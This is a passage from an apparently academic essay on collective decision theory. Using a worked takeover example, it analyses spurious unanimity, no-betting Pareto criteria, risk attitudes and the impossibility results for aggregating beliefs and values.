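The takeover meets this definition because each member starts with a sure 100 units and the total falls. It is therefore a bet, though it looks like an acquisition, and no shared belief would justify it for members who dislike risk or are indifferent to it.

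The result is different if the members' holdings already depend on E. Suppose that without any deal, member 1 will have 140 units if E holds and 60 if it does not, and member 2 will have the reverse. If both dislike risk, a trade that narrows these figures to 120 and 80 passes because it acts as insurance, while one that widens them to 160 and 40 fails. The earlier result does not require the members' general circumstances to be constant, though. Two people who bet on a football match also face risks to their health and savings, but these are unrelated to the match. Gilboa and colleagues suggest treating such risks as a separate part of the state and considering only beliefs that make this part independent of the rest.

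Their Theorem 2 describes what an outsider can learn when no shared belief could justify a gamble. A bookmaker who knows the members' utilities and has seen both vote for the takeover can work out, without knowing anything about E, that member 1 gives E a probability above 4/7 and member 2 gives it one below 3/7. She can then offer each an even bet of one unit, member 1 on E and member 2 against it. Each expects to win more than 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7 of a unit, so both will accept even if she charges each a fee of 1/7. The stakes cancel out, and she keeps 2/7 of a unit whether or not E occurs.

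If the stake is 70 units, each member pays a fee of 10. The winner then has 100 + 70 − 10 = 160 units and the loser has 100 − 70 − 10 = 20, the same as after the takeover. So for the members, taking over the facility is equivalent to betting 70 units against each other on E through a bookmaker who keeps 20 in total.

The theorem holds for any number of members and states. Whenever the members want a gamble that no common belief could justify, a bookmaker could offer them a set of side bets in this way that add up to zero in every state. She does not need to know their exact beliefs. The same bets work for any beliefs that would have led the members to accept the gamble, and from any starting position in which their holdings do not depend on the state, though she may have to keep the stakes small. In a large group, the bets may involve only some of the members. If a gamble passes, however,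 she learns nothing she can use. Agnes and Barry, for example, might both think the start-up has an even chance, and then they would have no reason to bet with each other.

John Wentworth's pizza committee was safe from this kind of loss, but a composite agent whose members disagree about E is less well protected. An outsider who knows nothing about E can take 20 units from its combined capacity, whatever happens, and both members will consent because each expects to gain.

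### Acquisitions that add something

A real acquisition usually creates some value. If total value rises in every state, and two risk-neutral members both want the acquisition, there is always a shared belief that would justify it.

This follows from Theorem 1. Let x₁ and x₂ be the members' gains in some state, and let w be the weight on member 1. The weighted gain is

w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂ = (1 − w) × (x₁ + x₂) + (2w − 1) × x₁

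If the weights are equal, the last term disappears, and the weighted gain is half the rise in the total, which is positive in every state. If member 1 has the larger weight, there must be a state in which it gains, or it would not have voted for the acquisition. In that state both x₁ and x₁ + x₂ are positive, so the weighted gain is positive. The same argument works for member 2 if it has the larger weight. The weighted gain is therefore positive in some state whatever the weights, so a common belief exists.

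If the loser of the takeover keeps 50 units instead of 20, the total rises from 200 to 210. Each member's possible gain is still 60, but the possible loss is now 50, so the product of the gains (3,600) exceeds the product of the losses (2,500). Any shared probability for E between 5/11 and 6/11 justifies this takeover. If both members gave E a probability of 1/2, each would expect to gain 5 units.

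But the members give E probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, not 1/2, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 38 units. They are still attracted mostly by the hope of winning at the other's expense, and Mongin's observer would still find that their reasons conflict. So a gamble can pass the shared-belief test even if the members' disagreement accounts for nearly all of their enthusiasm, provided they could also have agreed to it under some shared belief.

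This guarantee does not extend to three members. Suppose a third member also has 100 units and gains 30 from the original takeover whether or not E holds. The total now rises from 300 to 310 in either state. But members 1 and 2 still face the same gamble, and no single belief about E would justify it for both of them.

A gamble can also pass when the total falls in one state. Suppose that member 1 would have 200 units and member 2 would have 20 if E held, while member 1 would have 40 and member 2 would have 150 if it did not. The total would rise from 200 to 220 if E held and fall to 190 if it did not. This gamble passes because the product of the gains, 100 × 50 = 5,000, exceeds the product of the losses, 60 × 80 = 4,800, but only common beliefs between 37.5 and about 38.5 per cent would justify it. It still passes the test just as the start-up does, although the start-up is justified by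 any common belief above 18 per cent.

### A state that nobody expects

A more serious weakness is that the common belief can be anything. Go back to the original takeover and add a third state, in which the facility turns out to be so productive that both members end up with 150 units. Both members are certain that this will not happen and give it a probability of zero, so each still expects 132 units and votes as before. But suppose they both gave the third state a probability of 0.2, and gave 0.4 to each of the other two. Each would then expect to gain

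0.4 × 60 − 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 2

The takeover now passes, since any probability above 1/6 for the third state is enough if the other two are equally likely. The only change is the added possibility, which neither member believes in.

Gilboa and colleagues point this out, with a state of "eternal bliss" for everyone as their example. They conclude that one has to define the states carefully, and they think an observer can more easily get people to agree on what is possible than on how likely it is. That seems right for the price of oil, but it is less reassuring in their example of a regulator, where the parties presenting the list of states want the deal to go through.

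They also defend using beliefs that nobody holds. In their Example 5, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units and can invest them in a joint project. In state 1 Abigail ends up with 3 units and Bart with none, in state 2 the reverse happens, and in state 3 both end up with 4. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart of state 2, so both want to invest. If the three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3 units, so the project passes. An onlooker who sees two people stake everything on incompatible certainties has reason to doubt their judgement, perhaps including their shared conviction that state 3 is impossible.

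The defence works better for the other case they give, Example 4, where nobody is certain of anything. Amy and Bruce are considering a change that has the following effects:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's gain | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bruce's gain | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Amy's probabilities | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bruce's probabilities | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.375 |

Amy wants the change if state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce wants it if state 2 is more likely than state 1. A shared belief that justifies the change for both must therefore make state 2 more likely than state 3. Neither of them thinks it is, so no average of their beliefs would justify the change for both. But probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 for states 1, 2 and 3 would, and each is within 0.075 of the probabilities that Amy and Bruce assign to that state. If their probabilities are rough estimates, it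 would be odd to exclude a belief so close to both of theirs.

### Limiting the beliefs that count

One response to the third state is to accept only mixtures (weighted averages) of the members' own probability functions. If both members give the third state a probability of zero, every mixture does too, and the takeover fails again. A drawback is that Amy and Bruce's change also fails. With only two states, the restriction makes no difference, because each member accepts the gamble for a range of probabilities that includes its own, and if these ranges overlap, they overlap somewhere between the members' own probabilities.

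Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a compromise in which the common belief may be anything that matches the members' probabilities for every event on which they agree. In his example, Alice and Bob bet on the contents of a pillow that costs $90. They agree that there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a valuable goose-down edition, which they would resell, making $30 each. Otherwise, one of them will win $10 and the other will lose $100, depending on whether the filling is feather or polyester. Each sees an 80 per cent chance of winning the $10, and so expects to make a dollar overall. The bet passes the original test, because both would want it if they thought that goose down was very likely. It fails Qu's, because the common belief must give goose down a probability of 10 per cent, and their combined expected return is then negative, whatever they believe about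 the other fillings.

Qu argues that the case for overruling people depends on their beliefs conflicting, so it does not apply where they agree. Gilboa and colleagues would reply that people who are wrong about one thing may be wrong about others. Both points seem reasonable, and which matters more probably depends on why the members agree. Their shared probability of zero for the third state deserves respect if they agree because they have both inspected the facility, but much less if they have never thought about that state.

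Gayer and colleagues go further with a criterion they call Unanimity Pareto, which requires every member to expect all members to gain. This is the same as requiring the gamble to be good for all of them under every mixture of their beliefs. In their example, Ann asks her father about her bet with Bill. He tells her that if she trusts her own judgement, she must think that Bill is making a mistake and that she is taking advantage of it.

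This test is stricter than it may sound. Ada, another founder, will have to work 16 hours a day for three years, and is willing to because she gives her company a 90 per cent chance of success. Babbage, her investor, puts the chance at 30 per cent. He is happy to invest, but he thinks the deal is bad for Ada. The deal passes the original test, because Ada's belief justifies it for both of them, but fails the stricter one, because Babbage's belief doesn't justify it for her. The takeover in which the loser keeps 50 units also fails the stricter test, because member 1, who gives E a probability of 0.8, expects member 2 to lose 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 60 = 28 units.

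| Which common beliefs count | Agnes and Barry | Takeover | Takeover, loser keeps 50 | Takeover with a third state | Amy and Bruce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any belief (No-Betting-Pareto) | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Any that matches what members agree on (Qu) | passes | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| At least one mixture of members' beliefs | passes | fails | passes | fails | fails |
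| Every mixture (Unanimity Pareto) | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Every restriction requires the observer to know something about the members' beliefs, and the original test was attractive partly because it required no such knowledge.

### Splitting a gamble into steps

Unanimity Pareto has another advantage over the original test. If one change passes it and then a further change does too, the two together also pass. Gayer and colleagues show that this is not true of No-Betting-Pareto dominance. The takeover can illustrate how the original test breaks down. Suppose someone splits it into two deals:

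- In the first deal, member 1 gains 1 unit whatever happens, while member 2 loses 81 if E holds and gains 59 if it does not.
- In the second deal, member 1 gains 59 if E holds and loses 81 if it does not, while member 2 gains 1 unit whatever happens.

Both members want both deals. Member 2's belief justifies the first deal for everybody, since member 1 gains from it in any case, and member 1's belief justifies the second. Each deal therefore passes the test, but together they amount to the takeover, in which the winner gains 60 units and the loser loses 80.

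The method is to let only one member gamble at a time and to pay the other a little for its consent. It requires an outsider willing to take the other side in the meantime, because after the first deal the members together have 120 units if E holds and 260 if it does not. Gayer and colleagues prove that no series of passing deals can add up to a bet if each deal only redistributes what the members already have. But if any combination of results for the members is available, they prove that every unanimous improvement can be broken into steps that pass. An observer who applies the test to a composite agent's acquisitions one by one could therefore approve a series that he would have rejected as a whole.

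### Criteria that condemn the gamble

All the tests so far can only withhold approval from a gamble. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a criterion that can count against one.

They begin with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about the filling of a pillow. Joe thought it was 90 per cent likely to be natural down, and Bob thought it was 10 per cent likely. They bet $100 on it. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to make 0.9 × (100 − 50) − 0.1 × 100 = $35. But whoever was right, the loser would pay the winner $100 and a good pillow would be destroyed.

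Brunnermeier and colleagues treat every mixture of the members' beliefs as reasonable, and they call an option belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under all of them. They test for this in two ways. The first adds up the members' expected utilities with fixed weights. With equal weights, the takeover is worse than the status quo under every belief, because it always lowers their total by 20 units. The second uses no weights and looks, under each reasonable belief, for an alternative that would be better for at least one member and worse for none. If the probability of E is 0.8, the takeover gives member 1 an expected 132 units and member 2 an expected 48. Skipping the takeover and transferring 42 units from member 2 to member 1 would leave them with 142 and 58. There is a similar transfer for every other probability, so the takeover is inefficient by this test too.

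The criterion's stronger verdict requires more assumptions. The version with equal weights again requires the assumption that the group should care about its total. The version without weights compares the takeover with a different transfer for each belief, but if the members refuse the takeover, they will each keep their 100 units. Member 2 would never agree to give up 42 of them. If E has a probability of 0.8, member 1 does better with the takeover. Gilboa and colleagues give a related reason for being more cautious. They call an option dominated only if they can name a single alternative that dominates it.

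Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume the observer is sure that some members' beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, even if he does not know whose. They set aside people who merely start from different prior beliefs. If two members of a composite agent disagree about E only because they have different priors, and both have reasoned correctly from the evidence, the assumption of distorted beliefs does not hold, and this removes much of the case for overruling them.

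Their ranking is also incomplete, as they acknowledge. Suppose Bob had thought it 90 per cent likely that the pillow contained poison, and that removing a poisonous pillow from circulation was worth $100 to society. The bet would then create value on average under Bob's belief and destroy it under Joe's, so the criterion would not rank it as better or worse than no bet. Many acquisitions are probably like this, because people usually disagree about both whether an acquisition will create value and who will receive it.

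### Members without exact probabilities

A member may not be able to give E an exact probability. In one model, maxmin expected utility, such a member has a set of probability functions and judges each gamble by the one under which that gamble does worst. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) extends the test to this case by replacing the single common belief with a common set of probability functions that would justify the gamble for everyone.

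This allows more trades. Suppose member 1 will have 100 units if E holds and none otherwise, while member 2 will have the reverse. A deal would give each member 40 units instead of 100 in its good case and 10 instead of none in its bad case. No single belief justifies this for two risk-neutral members, because member 1 gains in expectation only if P(E) is below 1/7, and member 2 only if it is above 6/7. But if both consider every probability possible and each judges the deal by its worst case, both accept, because their worst case improves from 0 to 10, even though the deal halves their combined holdings.

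The extended condition does not justify the takeover. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* proves that if each member's status quo holdings are the same in every state, the extended condition reduces to the original one, with "at least as good" in place of "better". Each member has a sure 100 units under the status quo, so a common set of probability functions would have to give each of them at least 100 expected units from the takeover under every function in the set. But under any one function, their two expectations add up to 180, less than the 200 required.

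Even when the extension approves a deal, the members' agreement may not be sound. In the last example, member 1 judges its current holdings as if E were certain to be false, and member 2 judges its own as if E were certain to be true. They share a set of probabilities but rely on opposite ends of it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* has a similar example, in which two politicians with the same set of beliefs support a policy only because they disagree about both tastes and beliefs.

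## How attitudes to risk change the answer

So far the members considering the takeover have been risk-neutral, but other attitudes to risk would change the results. A member that can barely function on 20 units will want better odds before risking its 100 than a risk-neutral member would. A member that enjoys gambling may accept worse odds.

In expected-utility theory, the shape of a member's utility function represents its attitude to risk. If each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, the member is risk-averse and prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. If each extra unit adds more, the member is risk-seeking and prefers the gamble.

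### The odds each member needs

A member that expects to win with probability p accepts the takeover if p × u(160) + (1 − p) × u(20) is greater than u(100). So p must be above

[u(100) − u(20)] / [u(160) − u(20)]

The table gives the results for three utility functions. Its last two columns show how many guaranteed units the member would value as much as the takeover, first if it thought its chance of winning was 80 per cent and then if it thought the chance was 50 per cent.

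| Utility of x units | Attitude | Probability of winning needed | Sure equivalent at 0.8 | Sure equivalent at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log x | risk-averse | 0.77 | 106 | 57 |
| x | risk-neutral | 0.57 | 132 | 90 |
| x² | risk-seeking | 0.38 | 143 | 114 |

With the original beliefs, each member gives itself an 80 per cent chance of winning, and members of all three kinds vote for the takeover. The logarithmic member only just favours it, because losing would divide its capacity by five and winning would multiply it by only 1.6.

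Member 1 needs the probability of E to be above its threshold, and member 2 needs the probability of not-E to be above its own. Under any shared belief these two probabilities add up to 1, so a shared belief can support both members' choices only if their thresholds add up to less than 1. This is the product rule in another form. The thresholds add up to 1.14 for two risk-neutral members and 1.55 for two logarithmic members, so no shared belief supports the agreement in either case, and the logarithmic members are further from passing the test.

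Only two of the six possible pairings of risk attitudes allow both members to accept the takeover while agreeing on the probability of E. Two risk-seekers have thresholds that add up to 0.76, and both would accept if they agreed that E had a probability of 0.5. A risk-neutral member 1 and a risk-seeking member 2 can also both accept, but only if they put the probability of E between about 0.57 and 0.62. At 0.6, member 1 expects 104 units. Member 2 expects only 76 but values the gamble as much as a certain 102. In both pairings, the takeover still reduces the members' total from 200 units to 180, whether or not E occurs.

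### Why a bet can pass between risk-seekers

These two results are compatible with Proposition 2 of Gilboa and colleagues, which says that no common belief can justify a bet. The proposition assumes that nobody seeks risk. Its proof needs this assumption to show that anyone who accepts a bet must expect to gain from it, but a risk-seeker can want a bet on which it expects to lose. In the even-chance case each of the two risk-seekers expects 90 units, which is consistent with a total of 180.

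A bookmaker can therefore make money from members who agree about everything. Suppose both risk-seekers give E a probability of 0.5, and the bookmaker offers them a deal that leaves the winner with 142 units and the loser with none. The deal gives each an expected utility of 0.5 × 142² = 10,082, while keeping their 100 units gives 100² = 10,000, so both accept. The bookmaker keeps 58 of their 200 units whether or not E holds.

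The test looks for agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs, and these members' beliefs do not conflict, so this is not a failure of the test. Anyone who wants to stop them has to object to their taste for risk or to the loss of the 58 units, and Gilboa and colleagues' argument supports neither objection.

### An acquisition that adds 40 units

Now suppose that the takeover leaves the winner with 190 units and the loser with 50. The total rises from 200 to 240 whether or not E holds. A risk-neutral member favours the takeover if their probability of winning is above 50/140, or about 0.36, so any shared probability of E between 0.36 and 0.64 justifies the takeover for both members.

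A member with logarithmic utility backs the acquisition only if it assigns a probability of at least log 2 / log 3.8, or about 0.52, to the state in which it wins. The members win in opposite states and their thresholds add up to 1.04, which is more than 1, so no common belief would lead both to back the acquisition. Such a member considers halving its capacity exactly as bad as doubling it is good, and here the loser's capacity halves while the winner's doesn't quite double. At even odds, each member values the gamble at only about 97 units and would rather keep its 100. The earlier guarantee, that a common belief always exists when two risk-neutral members want an acquisition that adds value in every state, therefore does not cover risk-averse members.

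The case is close, and the verdict could depend on how an observer models the members. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who would take each party's utility function from a standard family. In one such family, constant relative risk aversion, a single coefficient measures how averse a party is to risk, with 0 for a risk-neutral party and 1 for a logarithmic one. If both members have the same coefficient, this takeover passes only when that coefficient is below about 0.88. Two regulators could therefore agree about everything in the deal but disagree about whether to approve it, because one thought the parties should be slightly more cautious.

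If the members could share the 240 units equally, the difficulty would disappear, because each would have 120 units whatever happened and would be better off under any belief and with any of the three utility functions. This comparison shows that the takeover combines a sure gain of 20 units each with a bet of 70 units on E. The bet alone could never pass for members who are not risk-seekers. At even odds, adding it to the sure gain leaves risk-neutral members no worse off, but it lowers logarithmic members' expected utility by more than the gain raises it.

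But the members might not choose the equal split. If each still thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, even a member with logarithmic utility values the gamble at about 145 sure units, so both would vote to give up their 120 units for the gamble. The split helps only if nobody offers them the gamble as well.

### Agreement that depends only on risk attitudes

So far the members have disagreed about E or have included a risk-seeker. Now suppose they agree that E has a probability of 0.5. Member 1 has logarithmic utility, and without a deal it will have 160 units if E holds and 20 if it does not. Member 2 is risk-neutral and has a sure 100. Member 2 offers 70 sure units for whatever member 1 turns out to have. Member 1 accepts, because its uncertain holding is worth only 57 sure units to it. Member 2 will end up with 190 units if E holds and 50 if it does not, so it expects 120.

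The deal depends on their different attitudes to risk. If both were risk-neutral, member 1 would not accept 70 units for something it values at 90. If both had logarithmic utility, member 2 would refuse because it would value its new position at only 97.

This agreement is probably spurious on Mongin's broad definition, which counts the actual values of people's utilities among their reasons, because the two members have different utility functions. Whether the deal meets his looser condition, that people rank events and outcomes in the same order, depends on how one describes the outcomes. If an outcome is a list of what each member holds, the members rank outcomes differently and the deal fails the condition, as does every ordinary sale. If an outcome is "I have 70 units", the deal meets the condition, because both members prefer more units to fewer even though their utility functions differ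 in curvature.

Gilboa and colleagues would accept this agreement. Their model treats a risk attitude as a taste, because it is part of the utility function, and they object only to agreement that requires different beliefs. Their start-up example works the same way, since the founder will not risk her own million and the investor is risk-neutral. Their view seems better. If E fails to hold, member 2 will have 50 units and may be disappointed, but that will not show it was mistaken about anything.

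The comparison with a taste in fruit is imperfect, though, because people do criticise each other for being reckless or timid, often with good grounds when the money belongs to someone else. So a member's liking for risk may be beyond criticism when the member gambles with its own capacity, but not when it gambles with an owner's.

### Risk attitudes outside the utility function

A logarithmic utility function can describe two different members. One may find extra units less and less useful, so that the 160th does less for it than the 60th, while the other may find every unit equally useful but dislike taking chances. Expected-utility theory represents both the same way. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a theory that separates them, risk-weighted expected utility. It adds a risk function, r, to a person's utilities and probabilities, which determines how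 much weight she gives to benefits she may not receive.

Her example is someone with a dull, stable job worth 4 who could join a start-up instead. There is a 20 per cent chance that the start-up will lead to an outcome worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would just prefer it. The calculation can be rearranged as a series of steps up from the worst outcome:

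1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

With the start-up, she is certain to get at least 1. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of at least 2 more beyond that, and a 1 per cent chance of the last 1. Buchak's theory replaces each probability p with r(p). If r(p) = p², the weights on these three further gains become 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, so the start-up is worth only 3.1001 and she should keep her job. Buchak calls such a person risk-avoidant. If r(p) is the square root of p, the person is risk-inclined and values the start-up at 4.88.

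Buchak requires that a risk function r satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and that it never fall as the probability p rises. Within these limits, she thinks coherent people may have different risk functions, because knowing how good and how likely the outcomes are does not settle how to combine the two. She adds that the range of reasonable attitudes is somewhat narrower than the range of coherent ones.

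A member that values every unit equally values the original takeover at 20 + r(p) × 140 and accepts if r(p) is above 4/7. A risk-avoidant member with r(p) = p² therefore needs a probability of winning of 0.76, almost the same as the logarithmic member, while a risk-inclined member with the square-root function needs 0.33. When the payoffs are 190 and 50, the risk-avoidant member needs 0.60, so two such members again share no belief that would justify the takeover, although they value every unit equally and the total rises by 40. The test's result for risk-averse members therefore does not depend on extra units becoming less useful.

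However, the separate risk function makes votes harder to interpret. A risk-avoidant member that puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent values the takeover at 20 + 0.64 × 140 = 109.6 units, the same as a risk-neutral member that puts the chance at 64 per cent. An observer could tell them apart by asking what each would pay for a prize of 100 units if E holds, and for the same prize if it does not. The risk-neutral member's two prices would add up to 100 units. The risk-avoidant member would pay 64 for the first and 4 for the second, a total of 68, because it gives less than proportional weight to any benefit that is not certain.

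Two people can share all their utilities and probabilities and still disagree about what to do. *What we together risk* (2021) describes two people who disagree about when to start a descent, only because one is more cautious. The worry in the takeover is instead that members may agree about what to do although their risk functions differ.

### When everyone prefers the plan that is sure to turn out worse

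Different risk attitudes cause a problem for the Pareto principle even when everyone has the same beliefs. In *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, Cibinel (2022) describes a dilemma that Simon Blessenohl raised two years earlier for anyone who chooses on behalf of people with different attitudes to risk. Sometimes, it seems, they must choose either an act that everyone likes less than some alternative or an act that is sure to turn out worse than some alternative.

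One can build a case of this kind from the takeover's numbers. Both members give E a probability of 0.5 and value every unit equally. Member 1 is risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p², and member 2 is risk-inclined, with the square-root function. They must choose between two plans:

| | If E holds: member 1 / member 2 | If E does not hold: member 1 / member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90 / 160 | 90 / 20 |
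| Plan B | 165 / 95 | 25 / 95 |

Member 1 prefers plan A, which gives it a sure 90 units, to plan B, which it values at 25 + 0.25 × 140 = 60. Member 2 values plan A at 20 + 0.71 × 140, or about 119, and prefers it to plan B, which gives it a sure 95. So plan A wins unanimously. But whether or not E holds, plan B gives each member five units more than plan A would give the other member. An observer who cares about units but not about which member gets them therefore knows in advance that plan B will turn out better.

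Plan A would pass the shared-belief test, since the members already share a belief that supports it. If they start with plan B, an outsider can offer them plan A and keep 10 units for herself in either state, and both members will prefer the trade. The earlier bookmaker created a new risk for members whose holdings were certain, but this outsider provides a service by moving an existing risk from the member that hates it to the member that likes it. The 10 units are a loss if one counts only units, but a fair fee if one goes by the members' own preferences.

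Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, draws a broader conclusion from a simpler case. One medicine will fully cure one of two patients, chosen by a fair coin toss, and leave the other ill. Another will half-cure both. If both patients like risk, both want the first medicine, so by the Pareto principle it is the better choice. Cibinel assumes that one act can be better than another only if its outcome is better in at least one state. The first medicine's two possible outcomes are equally good from an impartial point of view, so one patient cured and one ill must be better than two half-cured. If both patients dislike risk, the same reasoning shows that that outcome must be worse. The patients' health is the same in both versions, so something besides their welfare must affect how good the outcome is.

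The takeover between two risk-seekers has the same structure. Anyone who endorses it because both members want it, and who accepts the same link between acts and outcomes, has to say that 160 and 20 units are better than 100 each, although the total is smaller and the split less equal.

Cibinel limits the Pareto principle to people who share the same evidence and beliefs, know what is good for them and have reasonable attitudes to risk. This excludes cases like the duel, so an objection based on conflicting beliefs can't solve the problem. Philosophers have proposed several other solutions.

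One option is to give up dominance, the principle that an act is better if its outcome is better in every state. Stefansson, writing about how to distribute chances of survival, argues for this because he thinks dominance prevents a planner from properly respecting people's preferences. The planner may then choose plan A, but must do so knowing beforehand that plan B would turn out better.

Another response is to stop deferring to people's risk attitudes. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the view that we should defer to these attitudes when choosing for others, and objects to the claim that respecting them requires us to be risk-avoidant when choosing for future generations. According to Cibinel's later paper, Mogensen takes results like Blessenohl's to show that the reason for such deference does not fit with consequentialism, the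 view that only outcomes matter. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) replies that utilitarians have not had to consider justifying an act to each person affected because they have mostly ignored the possibility that rational people can differ. It adds that differences in rational belief cause a problem before differences in risk attitude do. If so, refusing to defer on risk alone would leave the original problem of spurious unanimity unsolved.

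Cibinel's own answer in 2022 was to consider what complaints people could make. On such a view, one might say that member 2 has little to complain about if it ends up with 20 units under plan A, because it wanted the gamble, whereas member 1 has more to complain about if it is left with 25 under plan B, because it wanted to avoid the gamble. This seems natural for consenting partners. But his 2024 paper shows that theories which go beyond welfare to respect risk attitudes either fail to respect the value of welfare in at least one important way, or give some people's welfare priority over others' because of their risk attitudes, even in choices that involve no risk. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) finds a similar conflict in judging how well off a single person is. No criterion can be rational, respect the person's preferences and also ignore her risk attitude when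 nothing is at risk.

Finally, one could define a person's welfare as whatever her choices under risk maximise on average. A unit would then be worth different amounts to member 1 and member 2, and plan B might no longer turn out better. Cibinel objects with the example of someone in pain whose welfare is all you care about. On this definition, there are cases in which you should not mind whether she is risk-seeking and in more pain or risk-averse and in less, but it seems clear that you should hope for less pain. He admits that this does not refute the definition, though it does suggest that a member's attitude to risk is a poor guide to how much its units are worth once it has them.

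## What a unified agent would choose

In *Decision Analysis* (1968), Howard Raiffa discussed someone who consults several experts about a decision and gets a utility function and a probability function from each. As Gilboa and colleagues recount in their 2004 paper, he noticed that every expert may prefer one option to another even though the second has the higher expected utility when one averages the experts' utilities and, separately, their probabilities. Raiffa thought that one should then choose the second option.

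The takeover is a case of this kind. The average of the two members' probabilities for E is 0.5, and the average of their utilities is half the total number of units they hold. A unified agent with this belief and these values rates the takeover at 90 and the alternative at 100, so it rejects the plan that both members vote for.

Raiffa's averages are just one way of forming a unified agent from the members. Some unified agents formed in other ways would accept the takeover, as the composite agent would. Which unified agents have a good claim to represent the members depends on what one requires of such an agent.

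### Why respecting every agreement leads to a dictator

Harsanyi answered part of the question in 1955, for members who all assign the same probabilities. He proved that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. So people who disagree only about goals can form a unified agent that respects whatever they agree on.

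This fails when the members also disagree about the facts. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that derive the group's beliefs from the members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. They proved that if such a procedure adopts every belief that all members share, and never chooses an option when all members prefer the same alternative, it must copy the beliefs of a single member, whatever the others think.

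Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a related result for two people in 1989, and Mongin proved one in 1995 for members who satisfy Savage's axioms. In Mongin's theorem, the members' probabilities differ and their tastes conflict to some extent. A unified agent that obeys the weak Pareto principle must then have either the same probability function or the same utility function as one of the members, and no unified agent can obey the strong principle.

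Suppose a unified agent acting for the two members of the takeover gives E a probability of 0.5 and values both members' units equally. Someone offers a deal in which member 1 gains 35 units if E holds and loses 65 if it does not, while member 2 gains one unit for certain. Member 1, who gives E a probability of 0.8, expects to gain 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 65 = 15 units, so both members want the deal. The unified agent expects member 1 to lose 15 units, which outweighs member 2's gain of one, so it refuses.

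Changing the agent's belief or its weights does not help, for the following reasons:

1. If the agent cares at all about member 1 and gives E any probability other than 0.8, there is a bet that member 1 likes and that the agent thinks is bad for member 1. Adding a small enough sure gain for member 2 makes the deal unanimous, and the agent still refuses it. To respect every such agreement, the agent must give E a probability of 0.8.
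2. By the same argument, if the agent cares at all about member 2, it must give E a probability of 0.2.
3. It cannot do both, so it must ignore one of the members. If it ignores member 2, it has member 1's probability and member 1's utility, and simply is member 1.

The argument requires many possible bets. An agent that only ever chooses between the takeover and the status quo can respect the members' agreement without copying either of them. One member becomes a dictator because a unified agent has to rank every gamble that anyone might offer.

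*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), the sequel to the 1989 paper, shows that the conditions for a compromise between two people remain very restrictive even if a unit can be worth different amounts to them in different states, as long as their utilities are identifiable. An observer who cannot identify the utilities may equally well describe the members as agreeing about E and each valuing units more in the state where that member wins. A unified agent formed from members described in this way can respect all their agreements, and with equal weights it would accept the takeover.

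Mongin treats the theorem as a clash between two requirements, that the group should be as rational as its members and that it should obey the Pareto principle. He reports that most writers give up the Pareto principle because they consider rationality indispensable. He adds that they still need to explain why a group should meet the same standard of rationality as an individual. His own argument from spurious unanimity also counts against the Pareto principle, without assuming that the observer maximises expected utility.

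A group can also keep the principle and give up being a unified agent. A working version of *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) describes how the economist Sprumont does this. He derives group choices from the members' preferences between gambles, without separating beliefs from utilities, but the group no longer maximises expected utility. The composite agent in the takeover doesn't either, since it makes every change that both its members want.

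### Agreement about the probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues weakened the Pareto principle just enough to avoid the dictator. They call a gamble a lottery if all the members agree on the probability of each result. A bet on a coin that everyone considers fair is a lottery, but the takeover is not, because the members disagree about how likely member 1 is to end up with 160 units. Their restricted Pareto condition requires only that the group be indifferent between two lotteries when every member is.

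They proved that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of its members' utility functions and its probability function is a linear combination of their probability functions, with coefficients that sum to 1. Statisticians call a weighted average of probability functions linear pooling.

The result for utilities is Harsanyi's. The result for beliefs is more surprising, since the condition applies only where the members agree about probabilities and yet it limits what the group may believe where they disagree. The proof goes roughly as follows:

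1. Take an event to which every member gives a probability of 1/2, and two outcomes that the group does not value equally. One gamble yields the better outcome if the event occurs and the worse one if it does not, and another gamble does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between them, whatever its tastes, so the group must be as well. The group therefore also gives the event a probability of 1/2.
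2. Now take two events, F and G, such that each member gives G the same probability as F. Member 1 might give 0.8 to both, and member 2 might give 0.2 to both. Toss a coin that is fair and unrelated to either event, and consider the event that it lands heads and F occurs, or lands tails and G does not. Each member gives this event a probability of ½P(F) + ½(1 − P(G)), which is 1/2. By the first step the group does too, so the group must consider F and G equally likely.
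3. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it. A similar mixing argument shows that the dependence is linear. Everyone is certain that some state will occur, so the coefficients sum to 1.
4. When the group compares lotteries, all the probabilities are agreed, and Harsanyi's theorem gives the result for utilities.

If everyone's probabilities are infinitely divisible, a theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees events that can replace the coin in the second step, for both the members and the group.

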